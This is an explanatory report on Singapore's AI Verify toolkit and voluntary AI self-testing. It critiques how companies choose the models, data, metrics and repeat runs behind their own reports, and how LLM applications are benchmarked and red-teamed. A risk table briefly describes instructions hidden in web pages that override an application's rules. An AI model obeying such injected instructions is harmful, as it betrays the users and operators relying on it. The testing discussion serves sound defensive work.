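# Voluntary self-testing of AI systems and the risk of assurance theater: the case of Singapore's AI Verify

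## What is voluntary self-testing, and how did AI Verify come about?

In voluntary self-testing, a company that builds or uses an AI system chooses the tests, runs them and records the results, and no law requires it to do so. Several governments and business bodies offer tools for this. Singapore's is AI Verify, a package of software and checklists that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, launched in May 2022. A company using it runs technical tests, which take measurements by running the model on data (accuracy on altered inputs, for example), and completes process checks, which are checklist items on which it states whether it has documentary evidence of some practice. The software then generates a summary called the AI Verify report. The company may show the report to customers, to a regulator or to nobody, and no outsider has to check it.

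People disagree about whether such a report gives an outsider good reason to trust the system or mainly makes the system look credible. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "tested", "audited", "certified" and "assured", which sound similar in a sales brochure but mean quite different things.

### Assurance, and who supplies it

The term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which for AI is trustworthiness. A company could do all of this and still give a sceptical customer no reason to believe what it says. It is therefore more useful to define assurance more strictly, as evidence that gives someone outside a company good reason to believe a claim about its system.

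Sources disagree on whether a company can supply assurance about itself. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes firms developing AI among those who can conduct assurance, while fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* counts only independent work and expressly excludes a vendor's checks on its own work. Neither definition settles the matter for assurance in the stricter sense above. A company's own test might be good evidence under some conditions and poor evidence under others, so the conditions of each test have to be examined.

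Assurance also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, treats a "level of assurance" as the auditor's degree of confidence in a conclusion. An auditor could therefore have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Standards bodies sort these activities by who makes the final statement. The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, uses "attestation" for a statement that a thing meets specified requirements. When the supplier makes the statement about its own product, the result is a declaration. When an independent body makes it, the result is a certification, which can cover products, processes, systems or persons, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). A customer can test too: a hospital might try a diagnostic model on its own past patients before buying.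 The standard has no special word for a customer's attestation. Accreditation sits one level up. It is formal recognition that a testing firm is competent, so it certifies the tester and leaves open whether any system that firm has tested is good. (The AI Verify Foundation, the body that now maintains the toolkit, accredits testing firms in this sense.)

"Audit" has the least settled meaning of these terms. It usually means a systematic examination by someone other than the people who did the work, but researchers differ on what it covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining the technology alone and "assurance" for examining both technology and process. One reason the paper gives is that "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive, while "assurance" suggests improvement that a company might undertake willingly. Other work uses "audit" for the whole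 lifecycle. A reader learns little from either word in a company's announcement unless the company also says who did the examining. Independent testing means testing by an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system. A deployer is whoever puts an AI application into use, whether or not it built the underlying model. An independent tester may still have had a limited choice of tests or been paid by someone with an interest in the result.

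### Three features that vary separately

Debates about AI testing often combine three separate questions: who runs the test, whether the law requires it, and whether anyone must publish the results. A personal tax return is compulsory, prepared by the taxpayer, and private in most countries. A listed company's annual accounts are also compulsory, but an outside auditor checks them and anyone can read them. A software firm that hires outsiders to attack its network gets an independent test, but it does so voluntarily and rarely publishes the findings.

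Each feature creates a different weakness. If a company tests its own system, the tester gains from a good result. If testing is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can decline to test, so the tested systems may not resemble the untested ones. If publication is optional, a company can withhold bad results even when the testing was careful. A government could fix one of these weaknesses without fixing the others, for instance by requiring companies to publish the results of tests they still run themselves.

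Only the second feature, voluntary use, always applies to AI Verify. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the toolkit supports both self-assessment and independent testing by third parties. A vendor's statement that it "used AI Verify" therefore does not, alone, show whether the company tested its own system or an outside firm did.

### From security theater to assurance theater

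"Assurance theater", a harsh name for unconvincing testing, adapts the phrase "security theater", which the American security expert Bruce Schneier coined in a 2003 book. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, called the definition "great" but disputed some of Schneier's other opinions. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, applied the phrase to measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His examples include photo-ID checks in office lobbies and the National Guard troops posted in US airports with unloaded guns after the September 2001 attacks.

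Two years earlier, Schneier had been more forgiving of security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) described a maternity ward that fitted babies with electronic ankle tags to prevent abduction. The United States had seen about 233 such abductions in 22 years, against roughly 4 million births a year, so the chance for any one baby was about 1 in 375,000. The tags did little to reduce a risk that small, but they calmed parents whose fear exceeded the danger, which brought their feeling of security closer to the reality. Security theater does harm when it raises confidence above what the facts support, and Schneier thought politicians and corporations usually used it this way.

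Assurance theater, by analogy, is testing or auditing that raises confidence in a product without giving good grounds for that confidence or changing how the product is made. Testing is therefore not theater if it gives outsiders real evidence, or if it leads engineers to find and repair faults, even when outsiders learn nothing they can rely on. A test that no outsider hears about isn't theater either, because it doesn't raise any outsider's confidence. The definition doesn't require bad faith, so a sincere compliance officer can produce assurance theater without knowing it.

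Schneier's defence of the ankle tags is hard to apply to AI. It would hold only if people trusted a given system less than they should. Schneier could show that parents were too afraid only because he had an abduction rate to compare with their fear. Someone facing an automated hiring tool generally has no such figure, and the test was supposed to supply one.

### How AI Verify came about

Singapore began with written guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework, which its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos on 23 January 2019. A second edition followed a year later. IMDA serves as the PDPC under the country's data protection law. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary and recommends practices for companies deploying AI at scale. These cover internal governance, the degree of human involvement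 in decisions, the management of models and data, and communication with the people affected. Companies that follow the framework must still comply with existing law. The second edition also left little room for outside inspection, since its annex states that an algorithm audit should happen only at a regulator's request, as part of a forensic investigation.

A self-assessment guide, the *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), accompanied the second edition. IMDA and the PDPC developed it with the World Economic Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed. It pairs questions with suggestions. The questions include whether the organisation has defined a clear purpose for its AI and whether staff who handle the system are trained to detect bias in data. Most of the suggestions begin with "consider", and the guide advises companies not to attempt all of them, because some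 will not apply. The guide was meant to help companies find gaps in their procedures, and a company could complete it without running its model.

According to *AI Verify*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, events in Europe pushed Singapore further. In January 2020 a leaked European Commission paper signalled that binding AI rules were coming, and later drafts could apply to companies outside Europe. Singapore kept its light-touch approach, but as a small country it expected to follow others' rules more often than it set them, so a tool that companies could map onto several regulatory regimes at once had obvious appeal. The pilot's organisers gave another reason in *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a 2022 post on the OECD's AI policy site. They called voluntary self-assessment "a start" but wrote that industry would have to show that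 it used AI responsibly in a way that others could verify.

Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022 as a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features for early users to try. The pilot covered eight principles. It applied process checks to all eight and technical tests to three: explainability (which factors drive the model's output), robustness (whether the model can handle unexpected input) and fairness.

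By then, ten companies had tested the toolkit, commented on it or both, according to *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), from Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information. They were Amazon Web Services (AWS), DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI and NCS, a Singtel subsidiary listed together with the Land Transport Authority, a public agency. The AI Verify Foundation's page *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists the same companies as consulted on the design and adds Basis.AI. Some of the world's largest sellers of AI therefore helped shape the instrument for testing it. This was a sensible way to get a tool that runs on real systems, but it also gave companies whose systems would be tested an early say in the tests.

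On 7 June 2023 IMDA made the toolkit's code open source and launched the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. By then the pilot had drawn the interest of more than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), though interest does not necessarily mean use. The toolkit could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, but a leaflet from the period, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, states that it could not test generative AI or large language models. This was a large gap, since ChatGPT had already been public for half a year.

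The Foundation filled the gap in stages. In May 2024 it launched Project Moonshot, a separate tool for testing applications built on language models. In April 2025 it incorporated Veritas, which serves the Singapore central bank's testing requirements for financial institutions. On 29 May 2025 it released a revised testing framework that covers both generative and traditional AI. The framework now has process checks under eleven principles: the eight that the pilot assessed, plus security, data governance, and societal and environmental well-being. The Future of Privacy Forum had found that those three were already on the list during the pilot but had no assessment method yet.

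### Who owns and steers the Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Companies join by contract as premier or general members. Under the Foundation's membership charter, neither tier has the rights that company law gives a company's members, so ultimate control stays with the government.

Day-to-day influence over the Foundation lies with a governing committee, which guides its strategy and sets the direction of its product roadmap. Each premier member appoints one representative to the committee. Only those representatives vote, with one vote each, and two-thirds of them make a quorum. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. In late November 2026 the premier members were AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro (which sells AI testing), Salesforce and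 IMDA. IMDA therefore holds one of the nine votes, while IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat hold two between them.

General members have no vote. There were more than 60 at the launch, including Adobe, Meta and Singapore Airlines. The statements collected in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* come from AI vendors, banks, consultancies and many testing or assurance firms, such as Advai and Bureau Veritas. Aicadium, a founding premier member owned by the state investor Temasek, now appears among the general members.

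This arrangement lets technology companies help design tests for products like their own, and lets testing firms help promote a market they sell into. The open code is a partial safeguard, because anyone can read how a test works and object to it. But it does not help with tests the committee never put on the roadmap, and outsiders have little way of learning what those were because the proceedings are confidential.

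### What the government claimed, and what it disclaimed

At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information presented AI Verify as the world's first toolkit of its kind, for companies that want to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner". Teo expected the resulting transparency to increase public trust in AI.

According to the same release, AI Verify validates what developers and owners claim about their own systems but does not define ethical standards. It also does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias, or completely safe. The 2023 leaflet put the lack of standards more bluntly, saying there is "no pass or fail". The pilot also had no thresholds. Companies set their own benchmarks, and IMDA hoped to collect enough of them to build industry norms later.

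Suppose a lender claims that its model approves men and women at similar rates. It chooses sex as the attribute to check, picks a fairness measure, runs the test and finds a gap of four percentage points. AI Verify calculates the gap, but the lender decides whether it is tolerable. The toolkit therefore checks a company's claim against the company's own measurement. This has some value, because the test could have found a gap of fifteen points, but it is much less than the name suggests. In the standards bodies' terms, a declaration needs specified requirements, and here the company must supply those too.

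The terms "objective" and "verifiable" need similar care. The tests are standardised, and the code has been public since June 2023, so anyone can inspect the method. But repeating a result requires the model and the data, which AI Verify is designed to keep inside the company to protect trade secrets and personal information. Only people to whom the company gives access can therefore verify a result.

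To its credit, the government stated these limits in the launch announcement. But a customer who is told that a vendor has used AI Verify hears the word "verify" first, and may never read the announcement.

### Similar tools elsewhere

The UK government has a comparable instrument, the *AI Management Essentials tool*, a ten-part self-assessment questionnaire last updated in February 2026. Its topics include record-keeping, AI policy, fairness, risk assessment and communication with outsiders. Companies answer most questions with "yes" or "no", or with "for all", "for some" or "not for any" of their systems. In one item, they report whether their risk assessments are designed to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", which leaves them to judge the validity of their own methods. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) offers a self-assessment guide aimed mainly at small firms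 without legal departments, and warns that it is not a comprehensive legal assessment of compliance.

The British questionnaire covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can complete it without measuring how any system behaves. AI Verify also includes technical tests, which produce numerical results that can reflect badly on the company that runs them. It is therefore a fairer case for judging voluntary self-testing than a questionnaire alone would be.

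## What does an AI Verify report show, and how much of it does the company decide?

The AI Verify Foundation offers a "dummy report" for download, the 71-page *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), about a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The lender, ABC Company Pte Ltd, is fictitious, the loan data are invented, and the checklist answers are placeholders. The report shows what the format allows a company to enter and how much a reader can work out from the result, but its figures are not evidence of how real credit models perform.

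### From principle to evidence

Each of the testing framework's eleven principles, such as transparency or safety, has desired outcomes. Each outcome has a process that should bring it about, and each process has evidence that it took place. For example, one outcome under transparency in the AI Verify Foundation's current framework is that the company tells end users whenever an incident occurs. The process is to have arrangements for telling them, and the evidence is a communication plan. A company with a plan can answer Yes even if it didn't tell users about its last incident. This is the usual weakness of checking documents. The usual defence is that an auditor can later ask to see a document, but can't inspect a company's intentions.

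*8. Complete Process Checklist*, a page of the AI Verify Foundation's user guide for the toolkit, defines the three possible answers. Yes means the company has implemented the item and holds documentary evidence. No means it has not implemented the item, and Not Applicable means the item is irrelevant to the use case. The company can explain each answer and write a short justification for each principle. The report contains these explanations but not the documents behind them. In the sample report, the justifications for explainability and data governance read "The company did not provide any reason", so the software will produce a report even if the company leaves a justification out.

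The toolkit has technical tests only for explainability, robustness and fairness, so a reader must rely on the company's own account for the other eight principles.

### What the technical tests measure

All the tests treat the model as a black box. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the company loads the model as a saved file. The toolkit then feeds it data and records the output, without looking at how the model works inside.

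For explainability, the sample report uses SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. The method began in game theory as a way to share a team's winnings among its players. A model that uses only income and loan amount might predict a 20% chance of default for the average applicant and 50% for one particular applicant. SHAP splits the extra 30 points between income and loan amount by averaging what each adds when it is revealed first and when it is revealed second. If income is revealed first, the prediction rises from 20% to 30%, and the loan amount then raises it to 50%. If the loan amount is revealed first, the prediction rises to 44%, and income adds the last 6 points. Income therefore gets 8 points, the average of 10 and 6, and loan amount gets 22, the average of 20 and 24.

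The toolkit does this for many applicants and averages the size of each input's contribution, ignoring whether it pushed the prediction up or down. The chart can show that gender affects a model's predictions, but not whether being a woman helps or hurts. The company also supplies the background data that define "average". The guide to the test settings, AI Verify Foundation's *7 provide test args*, recommends running the calculation on 100 test records, because larger samples take longer.

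The robustness test measures accuracy twice, on the company's test data and on altered copies of that data. For tables of data such as loan records, the toolkit alters the inputs with a method called Boundary Attack. It adds enough random noise to a record to make the model get it wrong, then gradually removes the noise while the model stays wrong, to find a small change that still causes an error. If accuracy is much lower on the altered copies, small errors in the inputs or deliberate tampering might change many decisions.

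The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, such as men and women, using records whose true outcome is known. The sample's annex has ten such measures, most of them differences between two groups' error rates.

The sample's summary page gives a score of three out of three for "tests successfully run". This means only that the software finished all three tests, not that the model passed any of them.

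### Inside the sample report

The checklist in the sample has 85 process checks, with 32 answers of Yes, 29 of No and 24 of Not Applicable. These totals are not meaningful, because the answers in ten of the eleven principles rotate through Yes, No and Not Applicable, and every explanation reads "This is a sample elaboration." The remaining principle, explainability, has one check, which is answered No.

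The placeholder answers in the sample report contradict each other, probably by accident, but the software produced the report anyway. The 2023 checklist contained the same data-quality check twice, in almost identical wording, under reproducibility and under data governance. The answer is No on page 27 and Yes on page 52. A real company could contradict itself in the same way, and a reader would have to compare answers 25 pages apart to notice.

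The software keeps Not Applicable answers visible in the report. For each principle, the report lists the criteria that the company has not fully implemented, including those marked Not Applicable. In the sample, for instance, logging of the model's inputs and decisions is marked Not Applicable, which would be an odd answer from a lender. The criterion still appears on the summary page for reproducibility, where readers can question it.

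The explainability chart is the most informative page in the document. It ranks the model's eight inputs, starting with loan amount, income, age, gender and race, and so shows that this lender's model takes an applicant's race into account. The report's checklist doesn't flag this. One of its fairness checks refers to sensitive features that "models should be prohibited from being trained on", and the answer is Not Applicable. But the chart page also advises companies worried about confidentiality to group the factors into more generic categories before sharing them. A lender could follow this advice and combine age, gender and race under a label like "personal details".

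On the robustness page, accuracy falls from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The automatic comment describes the fall as large but does not address the starting figure. It should have, because a lender that tossed a coin for each applicant would also be right about half the time.

The fall is hard to interpret. The annex shows one applicant before and after alteration. The original is 86 years old, with an income of 64,570, a gender code of 1 and a race code of 2. The altered version has an age of 0, a gender code of about 233,601 and a race code of about 37,768. No typing error would produce these values, and any sensible loan form would reject them. The Foundation warns in the annex that the method was designed for images and is "not well-tested" on tables. A lender could better test how realistic mistakes affect its model by changing incomes by 5% and checking which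 decisions change.

For fairness, the sample compares applicants by gender only, although age and race are also inputs to the model. The toolkit did not require this limit. It can compare combinations of gender and race, and the Foundation's own tutorial enters both for a similar mock credit model. The company in the sample selected two measures for the main pages. The gaps between the genders are at most four percentage points. According to the report, the company need do nothing more if it considers the gap negligible and acceptable.

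The fairness annex also contains mistakes. It swaps the definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and some of its figures contradict each other. The annex defines one measure as the share of positive predictions that are wrong and another as the share that are right. These must add up to 100% in each group, so the gap between men and women must be the same size on both. But the annex gives gaps of 0.04 and 0.026, and three more pairs of measures have the same problem. Either the toolkit calculated something other than what the definitions describe, or someone assembled the mock-up from different runs.

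The robustness annex also mistakenly describes the performance on the two datasets as "the same", directly below the figures of 50% and 26%.

The Foundation offers this mock-up to show companies what a report looks like, and readers need some knowledge of statistics to see its mistakes. Many customers who receive a real report will not have that knowledge. The mistakes in the mock-up harm nobody, and the Foundation may have corrected the software since.

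### How the choice of metric changes the result

The choice of fairness measure can matter more than any of these slips. For example, a model might flag likely defaulters in two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 500 | 200 |
| Will repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers the model flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| False discovery rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
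| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The two rates have the same numerator but different denominators:

$$\text{False discovery rate} = \frac{\text{repayers flagged by mistake}}{\text{everyone flagged}}$$

$$\text{False positive rate} = \frac{\text{repayers flagged by mistake}}{\text{everyone who will repay}}$$

For the same model making the same decisions, a lender that picks the false discovery rate can correctly report a gap of zero, because one in five flags is wrong in each group. If it picks the false positive rate, it must report a gap of 15 percentage points, and people in Group A who would have repaid are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B.

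Anyone who followed the annex's reversed definitions would calculate the "false positive rate" among people who will default. That is the share of defaulters the model missed, which is 20% in both groups, so the gap would disappear.

A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of a group that will default, FDR for the false discovery rate, and *c* for the share of defaulters the model catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is then

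$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times c$$

Here the FDR is 20% and *c* is 80% in both groups, so only the first term differs. It is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, which explains the fourfold gap in false positive rates. If the groups default at different rates, a model that makes mistakes can't give them the same FDR, *c* and false positive rate. The lender could cut Group A's false positive rate to 5% by wrongly flagging only 25 people there while still catching 400 defaulters. But then only about 6% of flags in Group A would be wrong, against 20% in Group B, so Group B would have reason to complain.

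AI Verify Foundation's *use fairness tree*, a guide to choosing a measure, acknowledges that there are more than 20 fairness metrics and that no one can satisfy them all at once. The toolkit offers a decision tree that tailors its questions to definitions the company provides, such as the sensitive features and the opportunity at stake. This is better than leaving the company to pick from a list, because a lender that answers honestly has to think about whom its errors would hurt. But a lender that already knows which measure makes its system look best can give the answers that lead to it.

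Specialists commonly make these decisions outside Singapore too. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as typical for AI experts to select the protected features and fairness metrics. AI Verify's checklist includes an item on consulting affected communities about the right definition of fairness, "where feasible", but the answer in the sample is No.

The standard report offers some protection against a convenient choice of measures. Its main pages show the selected measures, but its annex shows all ten, so if a lender featured the false discovery rate, the 15-point gap would still appear near the end. Even the sample's own pair of measures would reveal a difference in this example, because the second, the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged applicants who repay), is 80% in Group A and 95% in Group B.

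### The choices left to the company

The metric is one of at least eight choices the company makes. The table lists each choice and what a reader of the full report could find out about it.

| Choice | What the company decides | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which saved model to load | A file name |
| Test data | Which records to use | A file name and a sample size |
| Sensitive attribute | Which groups to compare | The attribute it chose; others only if they appear among the model's main inputs |
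| Fairness metric | Which measures to feature | The featured measures, and the rest if the annex includes them |
| Acceptable gap | How much difference to tolerate | The gap, with no limit to compare it against |
| Not Applicable answers | Which checks to set aside | The answer and any reason the company wrote |
| Repeat runs | How often to test before producing a report | The completion time of the final version |
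| Sharing | Who receives the report, if anyone | Nothing, if the company keeps it |

The company should make several of these choices, at least at first. A lender knows better than IMDA which of its models matters most and how much a wrongful refusal harms an applicant. But an outsider reading the report often can't tell why the company made a choice, and sometimes can't tell what it chose.

The sample report identifies the model and the test data by file name, and a company can give a file any name it likes, so a reader can't tell whether the tested model is the one now deciding on loans. With a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, anyone with access to the live model could check this, because changing the file changes the code. The current framework mentions checking hashes before deployment as possible evidence of a secure release, but the sample report doesn't print one.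 The requirements for test data are also loose. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* describes the testing dataset as "Any dataset to be used for Testing". A company could use the records it trained the model on, which would usually raise the accuracy figure, or last year's applicants, who may differ from this year's.

Repeat runs are harder to judge, because good engineers test, fix and test again, but a company can also keep drawing new test samples until one looks good. Suppose one random sample in five would show a gap small enough to please the lender. If the lender draws five independent samples, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The model is no fairer than before, and the report has no entry for the other four attempts.

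Under a rule in the sample's introduction, a report counts as an AI Verify report only if the toolkit generated it in accordance with the testing framework and nobody has modified it. A lender that deleted the robustness page or changed 26% to 46% could no longer call the document an AI Verify report. The rule protects the report from changes after it is generated, but companies make all the choices in the table except sharing before then.

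A report can be unmodified without being complete, partly because companies can customise its layout. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes how companies design a report page by page, and the pages they pick determine which tests and checks they need to carry out. The standard template requires the three technical tests and all eleven checklists, and its summary page counts any tests that the user skipped. But in a custom layout, the full list of fairness measures is a separate component from the selected ones, so a company could include one without the other. The wording of the rule doesn't make clear whether such a report would still be "in accordance with" the framework.

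The other feature lets a company run tests outside the toolkit's portal and upload the results to generate a report, without uploading the model, according to AI Verify Foundation's *getting started*. This suits engineers who want to test automatically every time they change their code. It also means that the numbers in an untouched report are only as reliable as the uploaded file.

### How the checklist has changed

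The current framework, from May 2025, has a longer checklist than the sample report, but published counts of its items differ. The framework document has 112 numbered items, of which 107 are process checks and 5 are technical tests. Eight of the process checks apply only to generative AI, so a lender with a traditional credit model now faces 99 process checks, compared with 85 in 2023. The AI Verify Foundation's website gives a number of checks for each principle, and these add up to 106. The website's figures seem to describe the generative-AI version, including its technical tests. They match the document's counts for that version on seven principles and differ slightly on the other four. The documentation for version 2.0 of the toolkit still refers to 85 criteria. A company that claims to have "completed all the checks" should specify which list it means.

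Some of the added checks are valuable. They cover telling users about incidents, protecting whistleblowers, shutting a system down safely and considering whether a method without AI would work as well. Another covers public reporting about the system and mentions the AI Verify report as something to share, so a company that keeps this information private should have to answer No to that check if it answers honestly. The revision also removed the duplicate data-quality check that caused the contradiction in the sample.

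Adding checks does not necessarily make the test stricter. One item on monitoring risk covers both reviewing the model after launch and assessing whether people could misuse it for cyberattacks or chemical weapons. A lender that has done the review but has not considered chemical weapons must give one answer for the whole item. Two robustness items still require the same evidence, a record of the model's intended uses, risks and limitations, so a company can use one document to support answering Yes to both.

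The revision also gave the company more discretion in one place. The 2023 checklist included a check on whether a model gives the same output for the same input, with a statistical limit that about 95% of the differences should fall within. The current version refers instead to "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". The change makes sense for chatbots, whose answers vary from run to run, but it also applies to credit models. The fairness item explicitly leaves the choice of metric to the system's owner too.

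### What an honest user learns

A company that wants to find faults can still learn a lot from the report, even if no outsider ever sees it. If the sample were real, the lender's managers would learn that their model is right about half the time and that race and gender are among its five most influential inputs. Either finding would be a good reason to delay the launch.

The checklist can be just as useful internally. One of the sample's "No" answers concerns tracing each decision to the version of the model that made it. Without that link, a lender can't properly investigate a rejected applicant's complaint, because it doesn't know which model to examine. Other "No" answers concern checking a supplier's accuracy claims and monitoring fairness after launch. Someone in the company would have to explain each gap or assign the work of closing it. Developers can run the technical tests while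 compliance staff fill in the checklist. The toolkit then combines the two, giving people who may seldom talk to each other a shared document to discuss.

An honest user can also remove much of the discretion before testing begins. The lender could write down which model, test records, groups and fairness measures it will use, and how large a gap would make it change the model. It could test race and age as well as gender, and log every run with the reason for each repeat. The toolkit requires none of this, but these steps take little work compared with building the model. A customer or an auditor could then compare the plan and the log with the finished report.

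## How do companies test their own generative and agentic systems?

The credit model in the sample report gives one of two answers, default or no default, and the lender's records show which was right. A chatbot can word a correct answer in hundreds of ways, so software can't score it by counting matches. The toolkit's SHAP and Boundary Attack tests also work on a fixed set of inputs, such as income and age, which a customer's typed question doesn't have. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) therefore lists the original toolkit as a tool for "traditional AI". The original toolkit's bias tests can still help with some applications built on large language models (LLMs), such as one that makes yes-or-no decisions about job applicants.

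Most companies also don't deploy a language model alone. A bank that builds a chatbot might rent the model from a developer, then add a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), documents for it to consult, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. The chatbot can be bad even if the model is good, and the developer's own safety tests won't reveal that. Singapore's newer guidance therefore concentrates on the finished application.

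### Project Moonshot and the first Starter Kit

Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source tool for testing language models, offers benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scheme for scoring the answers. In red teaming, people or another language model improvise prompts, following up on each answer to try to make the application misbehave. Benchmarks are easier to repeat and compare, while red teaming can find faults that nobody thought to include in a benchmark.

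In January 2026, IMDA listed ten benchmarks that companies might use, but only two were available in Moonshot. Six were still in development, including all five that covered facts, law or harmful content specific to Singapore and South-East Asia. IMDA recommended no benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because those tests depend too much on what the application does and which data it can access. A company that wants to test for either has to design much of the test itself.

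The Starter Kit is the manual for this testing. According to PR Newswire, IMDA released a draft in May 2025 that covered four risks. The final version added bias in decision-making. The kit draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested other companies' applications.

| Risk | Example of a failure | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | A shop's chatbot invents a refund rule | Compare answers with model answers or source documents; ask questions outside its subject |
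| Bias in decision-making | A hiring tool ranks women lower | Compare outcomes across groups; change one attribute and run the case again |
| Undesirable content | A chatbot produces hateful text | Measure how often this happens and how easily testers can cause it |
| Data leakage | An assistant reveals a customer's records | Try to extract each type of sensitive data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Instructions hidden in a web page override the application's rules | Attack it directly, and through material it reads |

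When companies test whether an application produces hateful text or leaks records, IMDA recommends that they also test whether it remains helpful, because a chatbot that refused every request would do neither.

The company first decides which of the five risks matter. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, did this with guidance from IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte. It focused on incorrect emissions figures, leaks of client data, and the risk that someone might manipulate the system into reporting zero emissions. A general benchmark would probably miss the last risk because it is quite specific to CREX's business.

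The company then tests the application as a whole and then its parts. IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the answers look good, because an application that retrieves the wrong documents can still answer one question correctly from the model's training data and get the next one wrong.

### Passing marks and sample sizes

Companies set their own passing marks, as they do with AI Verify, but IMDA gives them more guidance. For known prompts that seek illegal material, such as child abuse content, it recommends a threshold of zero failures. In other cases, a company can compare the application with human performance, the underlying model or a previous version of the application.

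Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. A chatbot tested on all the prompts could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and pass. However, agencies are supposed to investigate even a single failure of the most serious kinds, such as an answer that could mislead citizens.

The number of prompts matters as much as the threshold. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application fails on 1% of prompts, a test of 50 independent prompts has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no failures, so a clean result on a test that small is weak evidence that the application has no uncommon faults.

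IMDA warns about rare failures too, but its arithmetic is too generous. It states that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is actually

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A company would need about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers on average. If it relied on IMDA's figure, it would miss such a fault more than a third of the time, and a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a day would produce the fault about ten times daily.

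### Who marks the answers?

Simple rules work for multiple-choice questions but do badly on ordinary prose, since sentences with similar meanings, such as "Refunds are available for 14 days" and "You can send it back within two weeks", can share almost no words.

For longer answers, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a refund policy makes five claims, four of them correct, and a full answer would contain eight. The answer's precision (the share of its claims that are correct) is 4/5, or 80%, but its completeness is 4/8, or 50%. A company that reports only precision makes the same answer look much better.

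Companies often use a second language model to mark answers, giving it each answer and the marking criteria. This "LLM-as-a-judge" can recognise a paraphrase and mark thousands of answers quickly. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, concludes that such judges are necessary but need careful design and calibration against human judgement.

A judge's errors can be random, such as giving the same answer different marks on different runs, or systematic, such as preferring longer answers regardless of quality. A judge may also share the weakness being tested. If neither the chatbot nor the judge recognises a local slur, the judge will pass the answer that contains it. Companies can train a judge for one task to make it more consistent, but it may then do poorly on others.

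Overall agreement with human experts is a poor measure of a judge when unsafe answers are rare. If 5% of an application's answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe will agree with the experts 95% of the time. The company needs to check how many of the unsafe answers the judge caught, but a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about five unsafe ones. Moonshot's developers considered this kind of error when they chose a judge for one safety benchmark, and picked one that missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives they considered. Users can replace that judge and write their own criteria, which is useful for unusual applications but also lets a company try different judges until it finds a lenient one.

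Human reviewers can notice context that a model misses, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree about things like sarcasm and coded insults. IMDA advises keeping the scale simple, because reviewers are more consistent when choosing between "harmful" and "non-harmful" than when applying five grades of harm. Because stereotypes differ between countries, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together experts from nine Asian countries for a 2024 exercise on cultural bias. Red teamers sometimes mark the responses to their own attacks, and they may be too quick to count an attack as a success.

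IMDA recommends that automated judges do most of the marking while experts check a sample and help interpret the results. This seems right, provided the company also reports how often the experts disagreed with the automated judges.

### Testing what an agent does

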